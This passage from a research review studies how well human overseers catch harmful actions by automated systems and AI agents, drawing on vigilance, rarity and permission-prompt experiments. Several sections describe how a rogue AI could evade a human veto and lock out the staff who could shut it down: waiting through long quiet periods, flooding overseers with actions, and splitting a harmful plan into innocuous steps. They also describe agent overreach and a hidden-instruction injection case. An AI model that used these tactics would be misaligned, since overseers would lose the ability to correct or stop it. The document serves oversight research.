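In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested the idea with a task quite similar to a veto. Volunteers imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers representing activity on four servers. They pressed a key if the numbers, taken together, looked malicious, and did nothing if they looked normal. One set in five was malicious.

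In the model, the chance of pressing the key is

P = (1 − φ) × Φ[(*R* − κ)/τ] + φ × π

Here φ is the lapse rate, the share of the time that the person is inattentive. When attentive, the person estimates the average of the four numbers, *R*, with random error of size τ, and presses the key if the estimate exceeds the cut-off κ. The function Φ gives the probability that it does. When inattentive, the person guesses, pressing the key with probability π.

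Among 180 people who each completed a 12-minute session, the lapse rate (φ) rose from about 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, and π fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The cut-off did not change. The share of malicious sets that people missed through inattention, φ(1 − π), therefore rose from about 1.5% to 3.1%. The overall hit rate fell by only one percentage point, partly because people also became better at estimating the average, and this drop could be due to chance.

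An inattentive overseer would hardly ever veto anything, so π would be close to zero and a 7% lapse rate would reduce hits by about 7%. This reduction is small compared with the effect of rarity, but 12 minutes is a short watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people's minds wandered 24% to 60% of the time. Those figures are not lapse rates, because people still notice some things while their minds wander, but they suggest that 7% may be too low for a long shift.

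A one-minute veto window gives some protection against lapses. Most vigilance experiments use brief signals, and Broadbent, a founder of this research, concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. An overseer who daydreams for 20 seconds can still read the actions that arrived in the meantime. But if each action takes the full 8.6 seconds to read, the overseer never catches up, and once the lapses add up to a minute, actions start to take effect before the overseer has read them.

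### Learning during the watch that targets are rare

The rarity of targets may cause part of the vigilance decrement. Training sessions usually contain many targets, so people start a watch expecting more than they will see. As they learn the real rate, they report fewer. Craig reanalyzed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, where between 2% and 36% of displays contained a target, the amount of evidence people required before reporting a target also rose more during the session when targets were rarer.

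*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes a "vicious circle" that could make this worse. A strict watcher reports few targets, concludes from this that targets are rare, and becomes stricter still. Lyu and colleagues explain concept change by the reverse process, in which people who notice that they are reporting fewer targets loosen their criterion. Gawron judges that research had not clearly separated the vicious circle from rival explanations of the decrement.

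In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment on rarity, volunteers did five times as many searches at 2% prevalence as at 50%, so some of the extra misses at 2% could be due to the longer block. Adding a vigilance decrement to a measured low-prevalence effect might therefore count some of the same misses twice.

### Trusting automation that usually works

The first experimental evidence of automation complacency came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. They gave non-pilots a flight simulation with three jobs: tracking a moving target, managing fuel and monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Gouraud and colleagues report that people detected over 70% of malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand. When an automated system took over the monitoring and people did the other two jobs themselves, they detected far fewer of the malfunctions the system missed. This drop did not occur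 when they only had to watch the automation.

The experiment also compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. People who see a system's reliability vary have a reason to keep checking it.

Rarity alone does not seem to explain these results. More reliable automation leaves fewer failures to find, so if rarity were the whole explanation, high reliability should also have hurt the people who only watched the automation. Merritt and colleagues report that high reliability made no difference to them and did harm only when other work competed for attention.

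In eye-tracking studies, people who miss automation failures look less often at the part of the screen that shows what the automation is doing. Putting that display in the center of the screen did not solve the problem, so its position alone does not explain why people miss the failures.

An overseer with no other duties might escape this kind of complacency, but vetoing creates other duties. Someone who investigates one suspicious action for five minutes has to let about 35 others go by with little or no scrutiny, and someone has to deal with complaints about false vetoes. The minds of people with nothing else to do may also wander. Gouraud and colleagues describe a study in which pilots in a simulator were more prone to mind wandering at higher levels of automation when they had no tasks to perform with the system.

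Checking a reliable system less often can also be a sensible use of time. Some researchers therefore call it complacency only if the person checks less often than would be best. By that standard, an overseer could miss a harmful action without being complacent.

### A single failure and a slow decline

A rogue AI's first harmful action might come after a long period in which the automated defense worked well. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a similar situation, in which an automated system failed only once in a half-hour session. Across three groups doing different tasks, people were less likely to notice the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten.

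This result fits both the vigilance decrement and complacency. By the last ten minutes, people had been watching for longer and had also seen the automation work without error for longer. The falling block rates among people who approve AI agents' actions could also have either cause.

Automation can also get worse gradually. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which sixty people used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without warning. People checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

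Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the fall in reliability at which people have a 50% chance of having pressed the button. After 100 cases, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. The difference was statistically reliable only from 80 cases onward.

A higher threshold suggests that a good record made people worse at noticing a decline. The fitted curves allow a closer look. They imply these chances that a typical participant had reported a decline by the hundredth case:

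| Real fall in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the less reliable aid, people had a 31% chance of reporting a decline that had not happened. They did this much less often with the more reliable aid. They noticed a ten-point fall about equally well with both. The good record seems to have made people more reluctant to declare a failure without making them less able to detect one. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a good record encourages a more conservative criterion, so people dismiss early errors as bad luck.

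A decline in the running example would be much harder to notice. If the software's reliability fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the number of harmful actions would double from 10 to 20 a day. But a stretch of 100 actions, which takes about 14 minutes, would contain 0.2 harmful actions on average instead of 0.1. Even an alert overseer could not detect that change from one such stretch.

### Separating the three causes

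An experiment could ask volunteers to veto harmful actions in a simulated network, varying rarity, time on watch and past reliability one at a time to separate their effects.

| Cause | What to vary | What to keep the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect | Share of actions that are harmful, such as 50% or 2% | Time on watch; the software's earlier record | More misses at 2%, even early in the watch |
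| Vigilance decrement | Whether a harmful action comes after 5 or 55 minutes | Share of harmful actions; the software's earlier record | More misses after 55 minutes, fewer again after a break |
| Automation complacency | The software's reliability in an earlier session | Share of harmful actions; time on watch | More misses after a good record, mainly when volunteers have other work |

Some experiments combine two of these factors. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and looked for ones that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, and detection clearly fell over time.

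Past reliability is the hardest factor to isolate, because volunteers who see software perform reliably also learn that harmful actions are rare. Software that is right 99.9% of the time produces harmful actions only 0.1% of the time. Volunteers could carry the expectation that harmful actions are rare into the test, as the luggage screeners trained at different prevalences did. To separate this expectation from trust in automation, researchers could show two groups the same actions in the earlier session, but tell one group that software chose them and the other that a human colleague did. If both groups then missed equally many harmful actions, the expectation of rarity would be enough to explain the misses. If the group told that software chose the actions missed more, the difference would be due to trust in automation.

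For a real overseer, the three causes usually occur together because they all follow from software that works well. Its harmful actions are rare, and its good record grows longer every day. Since little goes wrong, the organization has reason to give the overseer long shifts and extra work. A rogue AI could exploit this by leaving the defense alone for months and then acting near the end of a busy shift.

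## Whether findings from search tasks apply to a veto

Vetoing actions differs from searching images in several ways that could raise or lower the miss rate. The overseer reads text and presses a key only to stop an action. New actions arrive whether or not the overseer has understood the last one, and whether an action is harmful may depend on what happened an hour earlier.

### Letting the time run out

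The lack of a "clear" button could be an advantage, because the overseer cannot press one out of habit or to dismiss an action sooner.

An experiment published in 2026 isolated this feature. In it, 80 students at Kyoto University looked for a T among L shapes. A T appeared in 50% of the displays in one block and 5% in the other. Half of the students pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent". The other half did a go/no-go task, in which they pressed a key only if they saw a T and otherwise waited for the display to time out. All the students knew which block was coming, and none received feedback.

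The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 40 students each time. In the first run, the go/no-go displays timed out after 2.0 to 2.9 seconds. In the second, each display lasted at least as long as the student had taken, on average, in an earlier test to decide that no T was there.

| Run | How students answered | Missed at 50% | Missed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (same time limits for all) | Two keys | 9.0% | 31.5% |
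| First (same time limits for all) | One key or nothing | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Second (personal time limits) | Two keys | 15.5% | 30.7% |
| Second (personal time limits) | One key or nothing | 3.3% | 11.5% |

The time limits applied only to the go/no-go students. In the first run, these students were not reliably better at finding rare targets than the students with two keys, and they missed more of the common ones, probably because some displays vanished too soon. In the second run, they missed about a third as many rare targets as the two-key students, with no increase in false alarms.

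The researchers describe this as a smaller low-prevalence effect, since misses rose by 8 percentage points instead of 15. However, signal detection measures calculated from the group averages in the second run show that the go/no-go students' criterion rose more when targets became rare, by about 0.63 compared with about 0.32 with two keys. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 4.3, while with two keys it fell from 3.8 to 3.4. The two-threshold model predicts a fall in d′ when people quit sooner. Removing the "absent" key therefore seems to have prevented early quitting without making students any more willing to call something a T.

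The exact sizes are unreliable, because the false-alarm rates at 50% prevalence are based on only about four false alarms in one group and two in the other. Another result also points to early quitting. Misses in the rare block rose from 24% in the first half to 37% in the second when participants had two keys, but stayed at 11–12% when there was no "absent" key.

Whether an overseer would benefit depends on how much time each action gets. In the second run, students in the go/no-go group spent about 57 minutes on the rare block, compared with 37 minutes for those with two keys. The researchers acknowledge that the longer viewing time might explain part of the improvement. Students also started each display themselves and had nothing else to look at while it was up. An overseer who needs 20 seconds to read an action properly, but receives one every 8.6 seconds, is more like the students whose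 displays vanished too soon. The overseer can also quit early without pressing a key, by moving to the next action before finishing the current one.

### Watching a stream

If early quitting causes much of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should shrink when people watch a continuous stream, which has no separate pictures to give up on. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. Some volunteers watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes, with a new shape entering every quarter of a second, and pressed a key when they saw the target. Others searched still displays of 24 shapes, each shown for six seconds. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

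The prediction failed. Volunteers found 48% of the targets at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%, averaged over both kinds of display, and the drop was about the same for moving and still shapes. They found rare moving targets least often, at 37%. A second experiment, in which people looked for a common and a rare target at the same time, gave similar results.

Becker and colleagues suggest that people examine fewer items when targets are rare because rarity raises the threshold for examining one. They build on an older model of search in which people first take in the whole scene roughly, and each item gets a level of activation that depends on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. People then examine only the items whose activation is above the threshold. In a still picture, a higher threshold looks like quitting early, because people soon run out of items worth examining.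 In a stream, they let more items pass without examining them.

This would be a problem for an overseer who uses one-line summaries to decide which actions to open. As harmful actions became rarer, a summary would have to look stranger before the overseer opened the details. Spare time would not help much, because the overseer would believe nothing left on the list was worth opening.

The explanation is still speculative, since nobody tracked the volunteers' eyes, and a similar study suggests a different conclusion. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, had students watch 35 disks that kept changing color and press a key whenever one turned green. Each green disk stayed green for two seconds. A disk turned green 60 times in one 15-minute session and ten times in another. Students missed a larger share of the green disks when they were rare, and were slower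 to report the ones they caught.

The cause of the effect in streams is less well established than the effect itself. In a later experiment, Chan and Chan varied the number of items on the screen. If rarity disrupted the choice of which items to examine, it should have changed how much the extra items slowed people down. It didn't, so they conclude that rarity mainly affects how people judge an item after finding it. But stricter judgment should also have reduced false alarms, and there was no sign of that. There was little to mistake for a target, though, because the colors closest to green appeared only on targets.

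Chan and Chan also tested whether students were less alert when targets were rare. They dimmed the screen briefly seven times in every seven-minute session, and students noticed the dimmings about equally well whether the session contained 42 targets or seven, though the statistical evidence for "no difference" was weak. Sessions that mixed two kinds of target, one six times as common as the other, gave a stronger result. Students missed more of whichever kind was rarer, although they must have been equally alert for both.

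The effect was small in the experiment with drifting shapes. If sensitivity did not change, the drop from 48% to 44% means the criterion rose by only about 0.12, compared with 0.74 and 0.95 in the early baggage and tool experiments. Targets were only four times as common in one condition as in the other, and volunteers received no feedback, both of which should weaken the effect. If the moving display had halved an effect this small, the reduction could easily have gone undetected.

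The stream made people less willing to report a target at both levels of prevalence. False alarms occurred in 1.6% of the periods with moving shapes and 19% of those with stationary ones. The lack of an "absent" key cannot fully explain this difference, because neither group had one in the second experiment and the rates still differed, at 8.5% and 25%. An overseer watching a stream may therefore issue fewer false vetoes but miss more threats than someone who reviews actions one at a time.

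Harm may also develop over time, with no single moment that reveals it. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, studied a simple version of this, inspired by lifeguarding. Their volunteers watched gray disks fade in and out and looked for one that stayed faint for longer than normal. The low-prevalence effect appeared here too, when the probability of a target was 25% instead of 75%, although 25% is not rare.

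### Emails and the prevalence paradox

The low-prevalence effect also appears in reading tasks. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the attack rate. Mitroff and Biggs had found the same kind of curve for illegal items in the baggage game.

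This is one of the closest experiments to the overseer's job, but it was small. According to the security company Kaspersky, it had 33 participants, all students, and the attack rate differed from person to person. If equal numbers received each rate, the 1% condition contained only 33 attacks, three per student. The experiment also tested only three attack rates, too few to establish how the miss rate changes as attacks become rarer. It is good evidence that rarity affects how well people detect email attacks, but it gives little idea of how many attacks an overseer would miss at a rate of 0.1%.

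Sawyer and Hancock describe what they call a prevalence paradox. When an automated filter removes more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer, so the person behind the filter becomes more likely to miss each one.

Despite the paradox, better filters can still reduce overall harm. Suppose engineers fix most of the faults in the defense software, so that harmful actions fall from ten a day to one, but the overseers' miss rate rises from 30% to 50%. The number of harmful actions that get through still falls, from three a day to one every two days. Because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, if overseers were missing more than a tenth of harmful actions before, a tenfold cut in those actions always reduces the number that get through.

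Fixing the software's ordinary faults makes the organization safer from accidents, but it does not make a rogue AI less likely to try to lock out the staff who could shut it down. It also weakens the human veto meant to stop such an attack, because the AI's chance of getting past the overseer in a single attempt rises from 30% to 50%.

Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether an attacker could create this situation on purpose to exploit the human operator instead of the software. An attacker could wait quietly for months, or could flood the overseer with harmless events. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer reports that people monitoring for cyberattacks did worse when attacks were rarer and when events came faster. If a rogue AI provoked the defense into taking 30,000 correct actions a day, the same ten harmful actions would make up 0.03% of the total, and the overseer would have less than three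 seconds to review each action.

### Harm that depends on context

When harm depends on context, the overseer's standard for what counts as harmful can drift more, and the harm is also harder to recognize. For example, revoking an administrator's credentials may be harmful only because of who else still has access and what the software has already done. The difficulty of recognizing harm affects sensitivity (d′), while most of the evidence about rarity concerns the criterion.

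According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Search experiments normally guarantee that the cues are available, because the target is somewhere in the picture, but a harmful action may leave no cue on an overseer's screen. The overseer then can't distinguish it from a correct action and will veto both at the same rate. Someone who vetoes 10% of correct actions would catch 10% of these harmful ones.

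*Beyond Accuracy* shows how well AI overseers can detect errors when the evidence is available. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements, and half of the recommendations broke one of them. The models could always see the review that revealed the error, and they caught at least 99% of the errors, even when the recommendation came with a false statement that someone had checked the requirement it broke. Interpreting the evidence was harder, and the models rejected many more correct recommendations when the reviews did not say which restaurant they described. The experiment did not test human overseers or errors whose evidence was hidden.

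Losing some of the cues that reveal harm can reduce detection as much as rarity does. The overseer in the earlier worked case catches 80% of harmful actions and vetoes 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. If harm became harder to recognize and d′ halved, the overseer would catch only about 41% of harmful actions at the same rate of false vetoes. In the 2007 baggage experiments, rarity reduced hits from 80% to 54%.

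Some problems appear only when the overseer looks at many decisions together. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which software invites four of ten men and three of ten women to job interviews. No single rejection shows a problem, but the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, which may break a fairness standard set by the software's provider. Inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the overseer still has to judge whether the difference is unfair.

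Langer and colleagues conclude that measuring how well overseers detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard for it. The same applies to detecting harmful defensive actions. If the software isolates a server that had a 60% chance of being under an attacker's control, and the server turns out to be healthy, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a veto would have been a hit or a false alarm.

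A rogue AI could also divide a harmful plan into harmless-looking steps. Suppose it stages four suspicious logins over a morning, and after each one the defense revokes an administrator's credentials, until nobody is able to shut the AI down. If each revocation looks only slightly suspicious, with a d′ of 1, and the overseer vetoes 1% of correct actions, the overseer would have about a 9% chance of catching each revocation and about a 32% chance of catching at least one.

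Judging the four actions together would work better. If the evidence from each action is independent, combining it doubles d′ from 1 to 2, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of observations. The chance of detecting the plan then rises to about 60% at the same overall rate of false alarms. But to stop the plan, the overseer would have to pick out the four related actions from more than a thousand in a morning and recognize the plan before its last step.

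Gaube and colleagues assign patterns of this kind to what they call systemic oversight, in which people study data from days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. Such a review may reveal what a rogue AI has been doing, but not within a one-minute veto window. Helping the overseer recognize more during that minute is also difficult. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is.

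An automatic alarm could flag actions that differ from the normal pattern, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who monitor AI agents need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. During a real attack, the correct response may be something the software has never done before, while a rogue AI can choose an action that the software takes every day. In such cases, an overseer who judged actions by how unusual they were would be more likely to veto the correct action than the harmful one.

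### How the differences affect the veto

Some of these differences make the veto more reliable than a search experiment would suggest, and others make it less reliable.

| How a veto differs from a typical search experiment | Probable effect on the overseer |
|---|---|
| No "no target" key | Fewer misses, if there is time to read each action |
| Actions stay open for a minute | Fewer misses from haste and short lapses of attention |
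| Little feedback on individual decisions | A weaker low-prevalence effect, unless the only feedback is about false vetoes |
| Continuous stream | The effect remains; fewer false vetoes but more misses |
| Text instead of pictures | The effect remains, at least down to 1% prevalence |
| New actions arrive at a fixed pace | More misses if reading takes longer than the gap between actions |
| Harm depends on context or on earlier actions | More misses at any prevalence, because d′ is lower |
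| An opponent can choose when and how to act | More misses, especially after a long quiet period |
| Harmful actions are as rare as 0.1% | Untested |
| Silence lets something happen | Untested |

The differences between search tasks and a veto that help the overseer mostly depend on having time to spare, which the overseer would not have in a busy defense system. The differences that hurt the overseer matter most against a rogue AI, because it can disguise its actions and wait. An overseer with enough time could catch ordinary mistakes that are plain from the text on the screen more reliably than the volunteers who missed 30–46% of rare targets, but would probably miss a larger share of disguised attacks than they did.

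The last row of the table may matter more than it seems, because silence had no consequences in the go/no-go experiment, whereas an overseer's silence lets the software act. If the software then does damage, the overseer can blame it, but an overseer who blocks a necessary defense has clearly caused the harm. That could make overseers more reluctant to veto than rarity alone would, or knowing that silence has consequences could make them read more carefully. None of these laboratory tasks can show which would happen, though people who approve the actions of AI agents face a similar choice.

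## What people catch when they approve AI agents' actions

Programmers already decide many times a day whether an AI system may act. A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by itself, editing files and running commands. It often asks the user for permission before a step that could do damage. If the user doesn't respond, the action is blocked, whereas under a veto it would go ahead. The job is otherwise close to the overseer's, and several experiments from 2026 measured how many bad actions people catch while doing it or something similar.

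### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

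The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, so the dangers it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

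Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support making the classifier the default, so it had a commercial reason to want manual review to look bad. Willison (2026), an independent developer, commented on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that people who face constant prompts stop checking them, but points out that the classifier let 11% of the commands through. Willison also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

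The testers may also have been less careful than a real overseer, because the code was not theirs and they had programming to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people who use agents have to supervise them while pursuing their own goals. Automation complacency appears mainly when people have other work, so someone whose only job was oversight might catch more.

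Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) directly. Its customers refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. Such a low d′ would be odd for commands that anyone who read them would clearly see were dangerous, so most testers who approved one probably hadn't read it properly.

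Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Rarity might explain part of this decline. A tester who sees the first dangerous command after 50 ordinary ones has experienced a prevalence of about 2%, compared with 10% for someone who sees it after nine. But the tester with 50 prompts has also worked longer and had more practice clicking "approve". People who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, in which case the two groups differed from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers are behind each percentage or how it chose when to make the swap.

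The experiment did not vary prevalence separately from fatigue or haste, so the decline could come from rarity, fatigue, haste or a mixture. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands in the early prompts, before any of these effects could have built up much. They may have expected every command to be safe from the start, or not thought that checking was their job.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps differently for risky work, and an AI model graded the harm.

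### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession undermines the inference. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful requests, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

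approval rate = 1 − [*p*H + (1 − *p*)F]

In the running example, where *p* is 0.1%, an overseer who wrongly refuses 3% of correct actions would approve 96.9% of all actions if they caught nine of the ten harmful ones, and 97.0% if they caught only one. Going from catching none to catching all ten would change the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of the actions, and so would look even more careless if judged by approval rate.

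The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or different people may have been using it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything, but they can reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find checking a burden. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

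In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which is close to the overseer's pace of one action every 8.6 seconds.

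In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, people may be more careful with dangerous requests than their overall approval rate suggests. But a rogue AI could avoid the extra scrutiny by choosing a kind of action that people rarely check closely. The figure is also self-reported, and the respondents came from professional contacts and online forums. To measure how much people catch, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, as they would in an experiment.

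### Approving more than the task requires

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

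One group approved or refused every action. A second group judged only ten, because an AI model had already cleared eight harmless actions. The third group wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| How the group gave permission | People | Overreach as a share of prompts | Overreach prompts approved |
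|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for every action | 34 | 39% | 40% (96 of 238) |
| For actions a model had not cleared | 44 | 70% | 46% (142 of 308) |
| Through their own rules | 35 | 52% | 67% (133 of 199) |

The rules gave the weakest protection. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Users had personally approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Most people had put off deciding by choosing "ask", which accounted for 114 of the 140 rules, and then said yes when the assistant asked. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than separate approval did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the model's screening, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

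Yan's experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved so much. They saw prompts only for kinds of action they had marked "ask", so their approval rates exclude people who had chosen "never". That exclusion can't explain the whole difference between them and the people who judged every action separately. For a $12 travel insurance policy, 31 of the 35 rule-writers saw the prompt and 19 approved the purchase. Even if the four who didn't see it would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% in the other group.

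Rarity probably doesn't explain these misses. Overreach was common in all three groups' prompts, and the group with the smallest share of it approved it least often. A low-prevalence effect would produce the opposite pattern. However, Yan did not vary the share deliberately, and the groups differed in other ways. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the misses either, since each person made at most 18 decisions.

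Haste is harder to rule out as a reason for the misses. People who judged every action took about eight seconds per decision, nearly the overseer's pace, although they had no time limit. They caught 60% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. Yan did not test whether they would have caught more by taking longer.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. A user might reasonably welcome the call even though nobody asked for it. Excluding the call lowers this group's approval of overreach from 40% to 32%.

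### What the prompt leaves out

A person can read an approval prompt carefully and still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including actual damage and security flaws. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. The collection includes only reported problems, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

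*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the information makes. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. An overseer faces the same difficulty with the step-by-step lockout described earlier.

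Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt. The first had a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, without labeling the action as a violation. The last two columns below are calculated from the group totals.

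| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 13% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Combined consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Fuller prompts seem to have made people better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones and more inclined to refuse. Rarity cannot explain the differences between the groups, because half of the requests were malicious in each. Fatigue from answering more prompts cannot explain them either, because each group made the same number of decisions. This experiment is therefore the best evidence that uninformative prompts cause misses.

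It is less certain that stating the consequence, as the fourth prompt does, works better than listing the same facts in a log, as the third does. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests with the fourth prompt than with the third, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each prompt.

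With the best prompt, people took 33 seconds per decision, almost four times the gap between actions in the running example. With the short description they took 16 seconds, which is still longer than the gap. Three overseers using the best prompt would not quite keep up even if they worked in parallel, and in the running example they work one after another.

### Finished work that looks right

Other people who supervise agents judge completed work instead of individual actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned everyone that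 passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how each failed attempt went wrong. In 29 of the 43 failures, people never made a check aimed at a particular requirement, though many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five they tested for the wrong problem. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it, and in the last four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Since a veto requires only recognizing that something is wrong, those last four would count as hits, and the equivalent hit rate would be 32 of 71, or 45%. In the earlier model of search, most of the misses resemble targets that the searcher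 never inspected rather than ones the searcher inspected and rejected.

The experiment does not test the effect of rarity, because the share of tasks with silent defects stayed at one third throughout. The results also don't suggest that people simply got tired, since their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first solutions had performed and learned that they were missing defects. They had also gained practice. Hasty checking may partly explain the missed defects. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

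After a visible failure, a single success may be enough to make people relax. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

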